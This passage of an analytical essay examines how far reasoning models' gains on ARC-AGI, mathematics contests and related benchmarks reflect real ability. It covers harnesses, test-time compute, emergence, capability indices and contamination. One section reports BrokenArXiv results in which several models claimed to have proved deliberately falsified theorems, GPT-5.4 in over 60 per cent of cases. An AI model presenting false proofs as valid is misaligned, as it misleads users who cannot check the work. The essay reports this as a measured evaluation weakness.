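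A wrong rule may fit every example and still fail on the test grid, but this check rules out many bad candidates with little computation. *ARC Prize 2025* describes two entrants' systems. Jeremy Berman's evolved candidate rules written in English, while Eric Pang's wrote them in Python and built up a library of reusable parts.

Adding Poetiq's loop to Gemini 3 Pro raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, but also raised the cost per puzzle about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $60 a puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the method still needs a model that knows enough about the kind of task, and the loops in use at the time were specific to one domain.

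Computation at answer time can solve some ARC puzzles even without a large model or any prior training. For each puzzle, CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts with a random network of only 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solved 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, which is far below the leading models but matches the winner of the 2020 competition.

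### What 1,024 samples bought

The o3 preview is the best-documented case of one model tested with two amounts of computation. Going from 6 samples per puzzle to 1,024 took about 170 times the computation and raised its score on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent, which cut failures roughly in half.

ARC Prize also published token counts, which show that the larger run made more attempts at each puzzle, of about the same length. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles and the larger used 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. OpenAI must have run many attempts at the same time, because the average time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes. ARC Prize doesn't say how the system chose its final answers from these attempts, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from voting.

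The prices of about $26 and $4,560 a puzzle are later estimates, because OpenAI never sold this model. ARC Prize first put the smaller run, with 6 samples, at $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, which implies about $60 per million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that figure on the day of the announcement. ARC Prize gave no price for the larger run. In March 2025 it switched to the much higher price of another model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 to the o3-pro price of $80 per million. At these three prices, the 6-sample run on the semi-private puzzles would have cost about $20, $200 and $27 a puzzle, respectively.

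ARC Prize's current table still lists $167 per public puzzle for the smaller run, apparently left over from the o1-pro estimate. At the o3-pro price, it would be about $22. Comparisons between these costs and those of later models are therefore rough, though the ratio between the two budgets hardly depends on the price.

Better scores have since become much cheaper, though it is hard to say by how much. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, or $100 a puzzle for a set of 100. ARC Prize has exceeded this limit on ARC-AGI-3, but Opus 5's run is very unlikely to have cost anywhere near the $456,000 estimated for the o3 preview. Since Gemini 3 Pro cost only $0.81 a puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 probably cost well below $100 a puzzle.

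### Was o3 searching for programs?

When Chollet announced the o3 results, he offered an explanation. He thinks of an ordinary language model as a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it. This works for familiar tasks, but a new puzzle requires combining several programs into one the model has never seen. He suggested that o3 does this by searching through possible chains of thought, each a program written in ordinary language, while a second model judges which are promising. He compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but cautioned that "we can only speculate" about the details.

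He based his case partly on the tens of millions of tokens a single puzzle could take, which he attributed to exploring an enormous number of paths. The token counts suggest a simpler explanation, since 1,024 separate attempts of 56,000 tokens each come to about 57 million. A model could reach that total by writing ordinary chains of thought, with no search tree and no second model to guide it. It may still have run such a search within each attempt, but the total isn't evidence that it did.

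DeepSeek's results are also evidence that special machinery isn't needed, since R1 matched o1 on the AIME with single attempts. Chollet had also speculated that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, but R1-Zero didn't need them. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI hasn't published how o3 works.

A looser form of Chollet's idea has held up better. *ARC Prize 2025* says only that a chain of thought can be interpreted as a program in natural language. Later models increasingly behave as if this were literally true. GPT-6 Astra, for example, invented a compact notation for its notes while playing ARC-AGI-3, with lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves.

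Chollet considered it a weakness that o3's supposed programs could not be run to check whether they worked. A harness that lets the model execute code removes that weakness. In one such setup, according to ARC Prize, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added code for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

### Memory between moves

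An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of moves, and the model's only record of the game is what the harness passes back to it. In July 2026, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model received its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part.

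OpenAI argued that much of Sol's apparent confusion came from this arrangement. It turned on two settings to keep earlier reasoning and summarise long histories, both of which it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave no separate score for each setting. The often-quoted rise from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent mixes two sets of games, because 7.8 per cent was Sol's official score on the semi-private games.

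ARC Prize used a bare setup because it wanted to measure the model without help from people who had studied the test. Such help can be very effective. The Decoder describes a trial with Duke University in which a hand-made harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's designers knew, but the same model scored 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, The Decoder reports. He conceded that using different settings for different companies' models creates "a potential parity issue", but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. Separating harnesses from general settings seems right, because people who play the games remember why they made their last move, and a setting that lets a model keep its earlier reasoning gives it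 no knowledge of the puzzles.

In September ARC Prize tested Astra both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
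| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent without the adapter and 98.6 per cent with it. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the differences among the adapter scores probably mean little. The differences between the harnesses are much too large to dismiss as chance variation. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than it did at maximum effort without it.

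More reasoning helped on the Standard harness, apart from occasional dips at the low setting. The runs with the most reasoning also cost the least, presumably because they wasted fewer moves. When Astra solved a game on both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter than with the Standard harness and took less than a third of the time.

ARC Prize maintains that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model plays with its maker's memory features. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

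TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although only Astra had the adapter. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7, is still very large, so better memory features can't explain all the progress between the two models. Sol also didn't come close to a perfect score when it kept its reasoning.

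Still, part of the weakness on ARC-AGI-3 came from the setup rather than the model, since OpenAI's two settings reduced it without any new training. A weakness of this kind can disappear as soon as someone notices the cause. To find out whether a model lacks an ability, testers should therefore first give it the memory it would have in ordinary use. They should also try it on tasks that the harness's designers have never seen, or they may credit the model with a solution that people built into the harness.

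## How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

Scores on both weak spots rose steeply, but steady progress can produce a steep rise if a test gives no credit for answers that are nearly right. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent of one another, then

P(correct answer) = q^30

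With 90 per cent accuracy per step, the model solves 4 per cent of such problems. At 95 per cent it solves 21 per cent, and at 99 per cent, 74 per cent. Marking only the answers would show a model going from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though marking the individual steps would show a good model getting slightly better.

### Grids and long calculations

ARC uses this all-or-nothing marking, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. On a 10-by-10 grid, 99 per cent accuracy per cell would give a perfect answer 37 per cent of the time, and 99.9 per cent accuracy would give one 90 per cent of the time.

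The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is a poor assumption for ARC. A model that has found the rule will usually get nearly every cell right, and a model with the wrong rule will get many wrong. When mistakes cluster, models solve more problems than the formula predicts, and the share they solve rises less steeply as accuracy improves. If the 30 steps came in ten groups of three that always succeeded or failed together, the model would solve 35, 60 and 90 per cent of the problems at the three accuracies above, instead of 4, 21 and 74.

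The formula suits long calculations better, but it doesn't account for a model going back and fixing its mistakes. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right at first and then corrects nine in ten of its errors ends up with 99 per cent right, and solves 74 per cent of the problems instead of 4. The rechecking that R1-Zero picked up in training could therefore explain much of its improvement, even if its first try at each step got no better.

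We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how much of o1's jump was real. If every question on the 2024 AIME took 30 independent steps, GPT-4o's 12 per cent and o1's 74 per cent would imply accuracies of 93 and 99 per cent per step, making o1's errors about seven times rarer. Assuming 10 steps gives nearly the same ratio. All-or-nothing marking made the improvement look more dramatic, but the underlying improvement was still large.

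### The dispute over emergent abilities

This argument comes from an earlier dispute about what happens as models get bigger. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, including multi-step reasoning, appeared suddenly in larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they called an ability emergent if models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then did much better. If they were right, tests on small models would give little warning of what larger ones could do.

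Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. When researchers counted only exact matches, GPT-3 and its relatives seemed to improve abruptly on problems with long answers, but on continuous measures of error they mostly improved smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a minimal version of the argument. Suppose a hidden score z grows with the logarithm of a model's scale s, so that z = a log s + b, and the model passes a test when z exceeds a threshold. The test result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, even though z rises smoothly.

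*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some real discontinuities might exist. Later work has found some. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at many points during training on two multiple-choice exams. They tracked accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and a continuous measure of prediction error. All three began to improve only after the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level.

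*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that had learned addition from different random starting points. Even with a continuous measure of error, their results fell into separate clusters. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also objects to the criterion Schaeffer and his co-authors used to identify a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would not have met it, despite the leap at the end.

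The choice of measure explains some jumps but not all of them. The dispute was about making models larger, whereas the reasoning models' gains came largely from a new kind of training. Schaeffer's point about scoring applies to both cases, but even with a smooth curve across model sizes, nobody in 2023 could have used it to predict when a developer would introduce reasoning training.

### When only complete success is useful

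A smoother measure doesn't make a half-finished task more useful. A proof with a false step is invalid, and a program with one serious bug may not run. If one version of a model returns a usable result on a 30-step job 4 per cent of the time and a later version does so 74 per cent of the time, the change is sudden for the user, even if accuracy per step rose smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the question depends on whether a model has mastered the task as well as on the mathematics of the measure.

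Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, gave leading models a lot of trouble at first, but half a year later the top ones won more than nine runs in ten at base difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. A run is a long series of fights, and losing one ends the run, so moderately better play in each fight could produce much of that rise.

The change is less sudden when a program can pick out correct answers, because a model that succeeds 4 per cent of the time needs only about 24 attempts on average to produce a correct answer.

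The smoother measure is most useful for forecasting. A researcher who tracked accuracy per step could have seen that a model at 95 per cent was close to being useful. But the researcher would need to know what the steps are, how to mark them, and roughly how many the task takes.

### Medals and release dates

Medal thresholds can make small differences look large. At the IMO, Google DeepMind's systems missed gold by one point in 2024, and each of the two models that won gold in 2025 would have won silver with one point fewer. The threshold also changes every year. Nvidia's Nemotron system reached gold level in 2026 with 30 points, which would have been five short in 2025.

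Release dates have a similar effect, because outsiders see only the models that developers publish. DeepSeek could watch R1-Zero's AIME score climb over thousands of training steps, while everyone else saw only the finished model. If a developer's models improve every week but it publishes only twice a year, its progress will look like two jumps a year.

### Evidence of a real change of pace

To find out whether progress sped up, researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong models. Single tests are no good for this, since they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines results from 41 benchmarks. The method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, resembles the one Balunovic and colleagues used for individual questions. It gives each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a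 difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and chooses the numbers that best fit the known scores under the assumption that

expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is an S-shaped curve, flat near 0 and 100 per cent and steepest in between. Epoch AI works out how much harder one test is than another from the scores of models that took both, so it can compare models that never took the same test. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

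Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, progress accelerates in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. These estimates are quite uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

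Both April and the end of that interval come before the release of o1-preview in September 2024, which seems to count against reasoning models as the cause. But the method may explain the early date. Because the two lines have to meet, the fit can't show a sudden step up and may place the bend too early instead.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to September 2026, fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. It rises by 14 points a year, while the non-reasoning line rises by 6. The lines would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards, so a step in September 2024 could make the trend appear to bend months earlier.

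On this reading, reasoning models brought an immediate gain worth about four months of progress at the new rate, followed by a steady climb at more than twice the old rate. Progress from one release to the next was much less regular. Claude 3 Opus came out 50 weeks after GPT-4 and beat it by only 0.3 points. The full o1 came out 14 weeks after o1-mini and beat it by 6 points, and the next record added 2 points 15 weeks later.

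Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation on three other measures: an index of mathematics scores, an index based on WeirdML (a set of unusual programming tasks), and the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. It repeated the analysis with scores filled in between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

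Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in training, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up depend mainly on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

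The most recent score is high even for the faster trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above the reasoning line's prediction of about 168. That score is at the very top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent forecast range, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that it is only one data point. Some separate evidence suggests a further acceleration. According to Globaia, METR estimated that month that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

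A single number per model can't show that a model is much better at some tasks than at others. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half a point apart on the index, but they scored 7.8 and 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. So the index can rise steadily while scores on particular tasks change suddenly.

The size of a point also depends on the assumed curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares this to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. It adds that benchmarks depend partly on the models of their time, so the index and METR's time horizon could both show a speed-up in 2024 because they share a measurement flaw. I think this is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio. It explains the whole change less convincingly, since o1 did much better than GPT-4o on the same AIME questions.

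### ARC-AGI-1 scores in log-odds

The S-shaped curve suggests a way to replot scores from a single test. The log-odds of a score p are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero, and each additional unit of log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If the index's formula is right, steady growth in capability produces a straight line when scores are plotted in log-odds.

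The size of a gain can look different in percentage points and in log-odds. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose from 41 to 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 88 to 95 per cent on the 2025 AIME, according to *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The ARC gain was almost five times as large as the AIME gain in percentage points, but about one and a half times as large in log-odds (1.46 compared with 0.95).

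The table converts ARC-AGI-1 scores for models that developers released to customers. The last two columns give the average monthly gain since the model in the row above.

| Release | Model | Score | Log-odds | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | undefined | – | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | −2.94 | 0.1 | undefined |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | −1.52 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
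| Dec 2024 | o1, highest setting | 32% | −0.75 | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| April 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | +0.12 | 5.3 | 0.22 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | +1.10 | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | +4.18 | 3.5 | 0.46 |

In percentage points, progress after May 2024 was about 36 times as fast as in the four years before. In log-odds, the speed-up depends on GPT-3's true success rate. Progress became about eight times as fast if that rate was 1 in 100, but only a little over three times as fast if it was 1 in 1,000, because the early years then contained more progress that the scores didn't show. Measuring in log-odds therefore removes most of the apparent acceleration, but a substantial part remains.

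After GPT-4o, the released models improved fairly steadily on either scale. The sudden jump came from the unreleased o3 preview, which scored 75.7 per cent, or +1.14 in log-odds, in the same month that the full o1 scored 32 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro reached about the same score as the preview eleven months later. Increasing the preview's samples from 6 to 1,024 per puzzle added another 0.81 in log-odds. Part of the December 2024 jump thus came from an expensive, unreleased system achieving scores that released models reached the following year.

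Log-odds are unreliable near the ends of the scale. Going from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 97.5 to 98.5 per cent adds 0.52. On a set of 100 puzzles, one puzzle therefore accounts for about a sixth of the final rise in the table. Without Claude Fable 5, the estimated speed-up falls to between 2.7 and 6.4 times. A score of 100 per cent has infinite log-odds, so analysts must replace it with a slightly lower one. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement also affects the latest version of the capabilities index.

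## How far the gains carry beyond the tests

Even a large rise in a test score may mean little outside the test. Developers may have trained the model heavily on that kind of question, the model may have seen the answers, or it may rely on patterns that happen to work on that test. Heavy training is the main worry on ARC, because the final test puzzles are hidden but everyone knows the format. Mathematics contest problems go online soon after students sit them, so the main worry there is that the model has seen the answers.

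### Practice on ARC puzzles

The o3 preview was trained on most of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and OpenAI gave ARC Prize no further details, so outsiders couldn't tell how much this had raised the model's score. This was legitimate, since Chollet published those puzzles for training, but it makes the result a poor guide to how o3 would have done on puzzles that OpenAI hadn't prepared it for. *PotARCin* cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on the same puzzles, and describes similar exposure as likely for other leading models.

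One way to check for overfitting is to change how a puzzle looks without changing its rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's.

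They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. That is plausible, but models may also have had less practice with grids of punctuation of any kind, and this was a preliminary test of one model. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1 when the digits were replaced with unfamiliar symbols, and still scored far above the 5 per cent that GPT-4o had scored with digits.

Hiding the test puzzles doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that reasoning models remain limited by the knowledge their training covered, and that this has led to new forms of contamination.

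### Claude Opus 5 and Witness

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, while Anthropic offered no explanation. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark and its format had become public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on annotated attempts at similar puzzles, including mistakes and recoveries, but there is no evidence that it used the test games themselves.

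Results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, suggest that the improvement was narrower than the ARC score implies. Opus 5 had beaten Anthropic's Fable models by about 10 points on ARC-AGI-3, but on Witness it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on genre-specific data.

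Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved on Witness more broadly, but by much less.

The two tests may also be hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares a player's efficiency. A model that goes from using four times as many actions as a human to twice as many raises its level score from 6 to 25 per cent. A test with a simpler scoring rule would show a smaller gain from the same improvement. The scoring rule can't explain why Opus 5 clearly beat the Fable models on one test and only tied with Fable 5 on the other, but a different selection of games could.

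ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, roughly level with earlier leaders. A large general improvement in reasoning might have raised the score on this test too, though scores were already so high that there was little room to improve.

The Witness results don't show what Anthropic trained on, and one person's private benchmark is weak evidence. Still, the results suggest that some of the improvement was broad and some was specific to this kind of game. Ning expects the improvement to broaden as researchers add more unusual cases. He thinks this happened in programming, where models first saturated simple benchmarks and later became useful coding agents.

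Epoch AI has tried to make such preparation harder. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* tests whether models can find the best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret.

### Right grids, unintended rules

A solver can also produce the right grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Beger and colleagues looked for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-style problems, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the output grid and the rule in words, and judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong.

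o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when they were presented as digits and it could run Python, slightly more than the 73 per cent people got right in an earlier study. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 per cent of the grids it got right, compared with about 7 per cent for people.

One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number standing for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude took the least frequent colours, sorted them by their numbers and picked the second, which happened to be the correct answer.

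The results were quite different when the models saw the puzzles as images. o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the problems. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 per cent. Accuracy was low partly because the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Grid scores therefore overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the puzzles were text and understated it when they were images.

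The comparison with people is less secure. The people saw pictures, in which colours have no numerical order, and might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen digits. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct grids. If all of these were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. A rule that fits every example can also be logical even if the designer intended a different one.

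These models date from 2025. *PotARCin* tests five newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five uses of a puzzle's rule besides producing the output grid. The model must write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles, the models gave the correct output grid 63 to 89 per cent of the time but passed all five extra tasks 21 to 58 per cent of the time. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five extra tasks 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

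Those last figures are very low partly because they require five successes. A solver with an 80 per cent chance on each task would pass all five only about a third of the time if the results were independent. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and there is no proper human baseline, only a check that at least one colleague of each puzzle's author could produce the correct grid. A repeat test of 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task is more informative. Given ten new versions of the tasks for each puzzle, the model failed at least once on 15 of the puzzles. It had evidently picked up something about these rules but couldn't apply them reliably.

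Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found similar unreliability in models that anyone can download. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and checked them by hand. Eight reasoning models averaged 54 per cent on the original puzzles, which had been public since 2023, and 31 per cent on the new ones. Some of the difference may be because the models saw the original puzzles in training, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For instance, they show counts as stripes over the input grid, whereas the originals usually used separate bars.

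Each new puzzle has ten test grids, and a solver who had found the rule and applied it carefully would get all ten. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten for only 23 per cent. It did well on finding centres (83 per cent of grids) and poorly on counting (33 per cent) and on judging whether things were the same or different (36 per cent). None of the models that lead on ARC were tested, so the results are better evidence about smaller models than about the best ones.

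### What carried over from ARC

The best models can infer rules they haven't seen before, since memorised answers can't explain their scores on hidden tests. They score as well as people on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and in September 2026 ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on hidden games, even with the less helpful harness.

Evidence from outside ARC is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* cites a run where GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Knowledge of the first game may have helped. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 solved a ten-room text adventure he had written from scratch to test new models.

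Models no longer have a weak spot on new ARC puzzles in a familiar format. It is much less clear how well they would do in a format that no developer had prepared for. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, ARC Prize recorded near-zero scores, which the harness and the scoring rule only partly explain. The high scores came only after developers had had months to practise.

### Old questions and near-copies

In mathematics, contamination is easier to measure because contests use new questions every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their adjusted 2025 results predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, exceeded its predicted score by about 40 points. The gap was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT tournament, which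 is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

Even new exams can include questions similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found this for 8 of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME and one question from that year's Harvard-MIT tournament. Most of these were among the easier questions.

This contamination is serious, but too small to explain the jump. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent on the 2025 exam, which was held after its training. Even if it answered all 8 familiar questions from memory, it solved about two-thirds of the other 22, whereas GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the 2024 exam.

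FrontierMath raises a different concern, because OpenAI had access to its problems. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see most of their solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use them for training, and Epoch AI decided to hold back the solutions to 50 problems as a check. It later held back part of Tier 4 too.

A verbal promise is weak protection, so the early o3 score deserves some suspicion. The latest result is harder to dismiss, because GPT-6 Astra missed only one of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4. If some of those problems were still withheld from OpenAI, the model missed at most one of the withheld problems.

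### Altered problems and false theorems

A small change to a familiar problem should expose a model that has memorised a method without understanding when it applies. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest MATH problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Some of the models' mistakes came from applying the original method anyway.

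The altered problems were also harder, so some decline was to be expected. Both models also came out before most of the progress in mathematics. Balunovic and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that altered problems may be too similar to the originals to rule out contamination.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes BrokenArXiv, a harsher version of the idea that uses recent research and 2026 models. Researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of new mathematics papers and made each one false, for instance by reversing an implication. They then asked models to prove the false versions. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or responds that it can't prove it. Another language model judges the responses, which is fairly safe here because it only has to determine whether each response claims a proof.

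The table compares the results from spring 2026 with the same models' scores on that year's USAMO.

| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 61% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but claimed to have proved more than 60 per cent of the false statements it was given. This is a serious problem for research use, since a user who can't check a proof may believe a false result. One likely cause is that developers train models on problems that have solutions, so the models seldom learn to refuse.

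BrokenArXiv doesn't show that the Olympiad proofs were hollow, however, as graders checked those separately. The six models also rank in the same order on both tests, which suggests that recognising a false statement improves along with the ability to prove true ones, only later. And GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GPT-5.4, which came out only a month earlier. (A high score isn't enough by itself, because a model that refused to prove anything would get 100 per cent.)

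### New contests and open problems

The best evidence that the gains carry over comes from questions that didn't exist when developers trained the models. The near-perfect results at the 2026 USAMO and IMO meet or nearly meet this standard. But these contests cover a narrow kind of mathematics, with problems that a student can solve in a few hours using school-level knowledge.

GPT-5.5's score of 74 per cent on ArXivMath is stronger evidence that the gains extend beyond competition problems. The test's 103 questions come from the abstracts of research papers from January to April 2026. Its makers remove questions that models could answer from earlier work, and they don't let models search the web. But every question has a definite final answer, and the models don't have to work out which questions are worth asking.

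Open problems avoid contamination almost entirely, because they have no published solutions that could be in a model's training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites several mathematicians who have used AI on such problems, including Edgar Dobriban in statistics and Johannes Schmitt in geometry. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems, number 728, more or less autonomously. The result appeared to be new, though the literature contained similar results with similar proofs.

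A success rate is hard to infer from cases like these, because people rarely announce the problems AI fails to solve. But the cases do show that models can produce correct mathematics they could not have copied.

AI models have overcome their weakness in competition mathematics on new questions as well as old ones, and their ability extends to proofs and some research. The ARC results don't support as strong a conclusion about abstract puzzles. But when a model says it has a proof, it is still much less reliable than might be expected from its contest scores.

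## Weak spots that outlasted the first reasoning models

Reasoning training closed the gaps in mathematics and ARC puzzles but left many others. In February 2026, seven months after the first Olympiad gold medals, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

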